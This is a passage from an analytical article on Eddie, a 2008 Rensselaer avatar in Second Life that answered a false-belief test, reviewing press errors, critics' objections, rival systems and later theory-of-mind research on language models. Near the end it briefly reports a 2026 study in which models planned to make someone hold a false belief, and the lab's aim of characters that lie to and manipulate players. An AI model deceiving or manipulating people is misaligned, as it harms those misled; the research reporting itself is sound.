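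Two outlets reported the planned use of a supercomputer as if it were already happening. According to the press office, the "proposed research would require" the supercomputing centre, and The Polytechnic also described its use as a next step. But iTnews wrote that Eddie "operates on" the machine, and Slashdot's *An AI 4-Year-Old In Second Life* (2008) described the technology as running on "the institute's supercomputing clusters". The error is partly understandable, because Bringsjord also said in the press release that truly convincing characters can only be built with a supercomputer's power, and a hurried reader could take Eddie for one of them. Engadget distinguished Eddie from such characters, reporting that a supercomputer would be necessary to mimic an adult.

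iTnews changed the tense of another claim. The press office had written that the lab's characters "will be able to" predict and manipulate human players. In the iTnews version, Eddie's partly developed theory of mind already "allows him to" do so. A reader of that story would credit a program that had answered one question about a teddy bear with the power to manipulate people.

Accounts differed even on what Eddie looked like. Rensselaer called him a four-year-old child, iTnews compared him to "a typical young boy", and the Edinburgh lecturer described a "child avatar". AP's reporter described a steel-grey robot with "lanky limbs and linebacker shoulders". Second Life users can change how their avatars look, so the lab may have used a child's figure at some point. More likely, the term "four-year-old", which described how Eddie reasoned, led people to picture a small boy.

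AP also gave the plainest account of Eddie's limits. In Second Life, he went only where Bringsjord and his graduate students placed him for tests. He could answer questions like "Where are you from?", but he understood only English that "has previously been translated into mathematical logic". Oliver's summary of the AP story left out the point about translation and told readers that scientists planned to let their avatars roam freely and were "getting close". Two days later, Franklin (2008) repeated the point in *Edd Hifeng Takes on Second Life*.

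AP's sentence about translation may mean only that the lab's translation procedures finish before the prover starts, or it may mean that the researchers translated particular sentences in advance. In the second case, a stranger who typed something new would have got no sensible reply. AP listed the point among Eddie's restrictions, right after explaining that he went only where the researchers put him. That suggests he could follow few sentences beyond those they had prepared for, whichever way the translation worked.

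## What critics said the demonstration did not show

Eddie's right answer depended on a premise that the researchers wrote and added between the two runs. Futurismic reported this complaint when the story broke. One reply is that all logicist AI works this way, and that anyone can inspect a written premise and argue with it. A programmer also told the program that located the wumpus what a stench means, and few people would think less of the program for that.

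But the wumpus rule is useful because it works on any grid, wherever the monster is. The perspective rule, which ties what people believe to what they have seen, would be useful in the same way if it gave right answers in situations it was not written for.

### How far the perspective rule reaches

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu extended this kind of reasoning a long way in one direction. In 2019 they reported that a newer theorem prover, ShadowProver, could handle false-belief tasks with beliefs nested to any depth. Applied to the bear and the two boxes, their construction goes like this:

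1. At level one, the absentee leaves and the mover shifts the bear to box B. The mover believes that the absentee believes the bear is in box A.
2. At level two, the absentee secretly watches the move from outside. The absentee now knows where the bear is, but believes that the mover believes that the absentee believes it is in box A.
3. At level three, the mover secretly watches the absentee watching. The formula to prove is B(mover, B(absentee, B(mover, B(absentee, bear in A)))).

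Each further level adds another secret viewing, and the two authors suggest picturing these as a chain of hidden cameras. They also allow for groups of objects, so a character can have beliefs about how many of several bears are in a box. Given proofs for each finite level, a special inference rule then yields a conclusion about all the levels together.

This is a real result for the method, because no scriptwriter could write out an answer for every level. But the levels differ only in who has watched whom. At each one, an object moves between the same two boxes, and people form beliefs by seeing things. The proofs therefore cover every level of one kind of story, but leave out the other ways people come to believe things.

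Small changes to the story can make the prediction wrong. If the mover phones the absentee and says that the bear is now in box B, a rule that covers only seen events still predicts a search in box A. The prediction is also wrong if box B is made of glass, because the absentee will see the bear on returning. The lab could write a premise for each case, though the phone call would also require one about whether the absentee trusts the mover. Someone would have to foresee every such case, and the scripted chatbots that Eddie was meant to improve on had the same weakness.

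In *Seeing is Believing*, the logician Thomas Bolander (2014) proposed judging systems like this by their robustness and faithfulness. He said a robust formalism should handle as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no strict limit on the layers of belief. In a faithful one, each event in the story should have a natural counterpart that a person could find without ingenuity.

Bolander's own first attempt shows how a system can pass the test for a bad reason. He used the Sally-Anne version, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. He represented the move as an event that Anne notices while Sally thinks nothing is happening. The formalism gave the right answer, that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. But when he changed the story so that Sally stayed in the room and Anne moved the marble in front of her, the鍵 answer was still "basket". Bolander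 had written Sally's ignorance into the description of the move, so her leaving made no difference. He fixed this by making what Sally notices depend on whether she can see Anne at the time.

The researchers could have run the same check on Eddie by having the departing avatar stay in the room, moving the bear and asking the usual question. If Eddie's software used the avatars' positions to work out who saw the move, the answer should have changed to box B. If the researchers instead typed in that the departing avatar did not see the move, they supplied most of the answer along with the rule. No known account of the demonstration mentions this test.

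Even Bolander's repaired system could not handle tasks in which someone says something untrue. In slides from the same year, *False-belief tasks and their formalisation* (2014), Bolander also questioned the assumption that people who see nothing happen believe that nothing has happened, since Sally might suspect that Anne is going to trick her. Both gaps matter for the Rensselaer plan, which called for characters that lie and betray. For example, a negotiator would get poor training from a simulated hostage-taker who never suspects a trick.

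### A narrow system in a virtual world

Satinder Singh, a reinforcement-learning researcher, discussed Eddie in *AI in Second Life (post 1)* on 29 May 2008 and doubted that the system was general. He had found slides of the Memphis talk but no paper. He concluded that the team had used its earlier general-purpose work on question answering to build "a specific narrow system that can basically do this one task". He considered the task fairly straightforward, but found the larger aim of building agents that reason about other agents' mental states praiseworthy, "at least at first glance".

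Singh's complaint was about Eddie. Even a general theorem prover can answer questions about only one story if it has premises for only that story. The lab could reply that its prover was not specific to bears, and that the lab later applied related logics to the puzzles about wise men and pills. This is a good defence of the prover, but it does not answer the complaint about Eddie.

Singh also wondered what Second Life added, since Eddie was talking to the experiment's designers, not to an arbitrary player. The best answer is that a virtual world is a cheap, controlled place to test. The software needs no camera or mechanical arm, and the experimenters can put every object back exactly where it was and rerun the scene. Michael Mateas had made a similar point to the Associated Press.

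That is a fair reason to prefer a virtual world to a robotics laboratory. But easy repetition is most valuable when the experimenters vary the scene, and the lab publicised only one story, perhaps with two sets of props. The lab also kept Eddie away from the many strangers in Second Life, who could have moved the bear themselves and asked their own questions.

Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, describe how a controlled world might be used more fully. They reviewed 21 tasks from research on social reasoning in children and animals, and began building versions for software in a flat grid world. They planned several variants of each task, with the controls that psychologists use to rule out simpler explanations of a success. By their count, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues' 1985 false-belief study of 61 children had three control conditions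 for one test condition.

Their grid has none of Second Life's scenery, which supports Singh's doubt. A false-belief task needs objects, places and lines of sight, and a much plainer world can supply them. Second Life did offer a setting close to the games the lab wanted to build characters for, and an audience that could immediately see what was happening.

### Whether Eddie models children

In 2019, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu told a cognitive science conference that the lab had been the first to robustly model in logic both passing and failing the false-belief test. That claim fits poorly with the lab's 2008 disclaimer about explaining human behaviour.

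The two statements are compatible if "modelling" means producing the answers that children produce, which Eddie did. A more demanding kind of model would produce those answers for the same reasons children do. The change between Eddie's two runs was a new piece of knowledge, the perspective rule, and in such a model it would have to resemble what changes in a child at around age four.

The 2007 paper *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, by Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis, argues that three-year-olds already have this knowledge. (Nicholas Cassimatis worked in the same Rensselaer department as Bringsjord.) The paper cites research in which very young children seem to understand that what people can see affects what they know. On this account, the younger children have yet to learn when to pay attention to that knowledge.

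Their computer model has the same five rules at both ages. One rule is that an agent with a line of sight to an object knows where it is, and another is that objects will probably stay where they are. In their version of the task, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside, and the cookie then moves to jar B. The program deals with this as follows:

1. It sets up an imaginary world in which it is Sue.
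2. It copies its own beliefs into that world, slightly weakened so that other information can override them.
3. One of the copied beliefs is that the cookie is in jar B, so it predicts that Sue thinks so too. This is the three-year-old's mistake.
4. After a number of bad predictions, it learns to associate such mistakes with differences between its own line of sight and the other person's.
5. It now concentrates on what Sue could see. She last saw the cookie in jar A, so it gives that answer.

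The program therefore learns to move from the wrong answer to the right one, whereas the Rensselaer researchers made that change to Eddie by hand. Bello and colleagues also discuss a statistical model by Noah Goodman's group. It starts as a "copy theorist", which assumes that others know whatever is true, and surprise gradually shifts it towards a "perspective theorist", which considers what others can see. Eddie's two runs resemble the beginning and end of that process. Bello and colleagues object that if children understand early on that seeing matters, a switch between these two theories does not explain much about what happens at age four.

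Braüner holds that children who fail the test are answering a different question, and he derives their wrong answer from principles that he also uses to derive the right one. Suppose that a child called Peter watches the Sally-Anne story. Peter saw the marble in the box, and people believe what they see. He then saw nobody move it again, so he still believes that it is in the box. This conclusion is correct about Peter's own belief but not about Sally's.

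Braüner cites a detail of Baron-Cohen's study as evidence that children who fail the false-belief test report reality as they know it. On the second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket. The autistic children who had pointed to the box on the first trial now pointed to the pocket, so they were following the marble rather than sticking with one wrong container.

Eddie's answer, "box B", doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a child who lacks the rule, one who attends to the wrong thing and one who answers from his own viewpoint would all give it. In an experiment that Braüner describes, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked adults to rate how likely Sally was to look in each of four containers. People who knew where the object really was gave that place a higher rating than people who knew only that it had moved. Adults surely know that belief depends on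 seeing, yet their own knowledge still influenced their answers. A premise that is either present or absent does not explain this partial influence. The influence fits better with Bello and colleagues' view that a person's own beliefs carry over and attention has to override them.

Nested beliefs raise a further difficulty for treating Eddie's successors as models of people. In *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada start from the finding that people struggle more as the layers of belief increase. They criticise standard logics of belief for assuming that a reasoner keeps track of everything that everyone considers possible. In their alternative, the reasoner remembers only where things were and who could see what at each moment. To work out what Anne thinks Sally believes about a marble, the reasoner searches back for the last moment when Anne could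 see Sally and Sally could see the marble. The question gets harder when the reasoner has to keep more past moments in mind.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu expected an objection about human limits and replied that many of their college-level subjects had "little trouble proving correct answers" at any level. But writing out a proof is a different task from keeping track of who thinks what during a conversation, which is closer to what children do in the test. The disclaimer in the 2008 press release is still the safer description of Eddie.

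### Earlier programs that took the test

Eddie was not the first program to solve a false-belief task. Singh mentioned having seen similar work, including a project from roboticist Cynthia Breazeal's laboratory. In *Seeing is Believing*, a talk with the same title as his paper, Bolander (2016) compared several such systems, including Eddie, Breazeal's robot Leonardo and CRIBB, published by Wahl and Spada in 2000. The table below adds the model by Bello and colleagues. A system with one layer of belief can represent "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", and a system with two layers can represent "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket".

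| System | Method | Layers of belief | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIBB | Prolog, a programming language based on logic | Up to two | Recognises goals and plans |
| Model by Bello and colleagues | Several reasoning methods coordinated by a focus of attention | One in the published task | Learns from bad predictions |
| Eddie | Event calculus | One | Controls a Second Life avatar |
| Leonardo | C5, a software architecture for agents | One | Recognises goals and learns |

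CRIBB preceded Eddie by several years and handled one more level of nested belief. It could also recognise goals, which Eddie did not need to do because the question about where the absentee would look for the bear assumed that the absentee wanted it. Leonardo, a physical robot, combined goal recognition with learning. Bolander cites a 2011 publication for Leonardo, so his comparison does not settle whether the robot solved the task before Eddie, though Singh's remark shows that related work was known by May 2008.

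The Rensselaer lab's claim to priority rests on its use of formal logic. Bolander's entry for CRIBB complicates this claim because it lists the program as written in Prolog, and Prolog programs consist largely of logical rules. The claim can still hold, because a programmer can write rules in Prolog without defining a logic of belief that has its own operators and rules of proof. But the lab would then be first only in its method, since other programs could already pass false-belief tests. Modelling both the wrong and the right answer was not new either. Bello and colleagues had done it by 2007 and added an account of how one leads to the other. The only special feature Bolander lists for Eddie is the Second Life avatar, which Singh thought had added little.

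A similar qualification applies to the 2019 result. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote that nobody had previously modelled the task in logic beyond level two. Bolander had by then written that Braüner's 2013 logic had no limit on the layers of belief, and that neither did a 2013 model of child development built without such a logic. The claim may still hold for working simulations, because being able to handle any depth in principle is not the same as running the proofs. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020), Dissing and Bolander used a logic-based system to let a physical humanoid robot reason about others' beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs.

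### What one correct answer can show

Eddie had only two boxes to choose from, so a coin toss could have produced the same right answer. Michelson and colleagues caution that success on any one task of this kind need not indicate a specific skill, and research on language models has shown why. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes how Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that someone who had not looked inside would expect chocolate, but in many cases it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Newer models do much better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading ones match people on many theory-of-mind tests. But familiarity with a test can inflate a score. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used three stories, two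 of them modified from the original, for each of two levels of the Sally-Anne task. The researchers warned that good results might still reflect how well known the test is, because all three stories had the same general structure.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) made a larger change by requiring models to plan and act to make someone else hold a given belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. People also found the false beliefs harder. A correct prediction about the bear is therefore weak evidence for the lab's further promise that its characters would manipulate players. Eddie could not have picked up the answer from published stories, as a language model might, but his builders knew the test when they wrote his premises. One staged trial cannot show whether their rule works in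 general or only fits the story they wrote it for. Variations on the story could test this, for example by having the character who originally leaves stay in the room or by letting that character see through the box.
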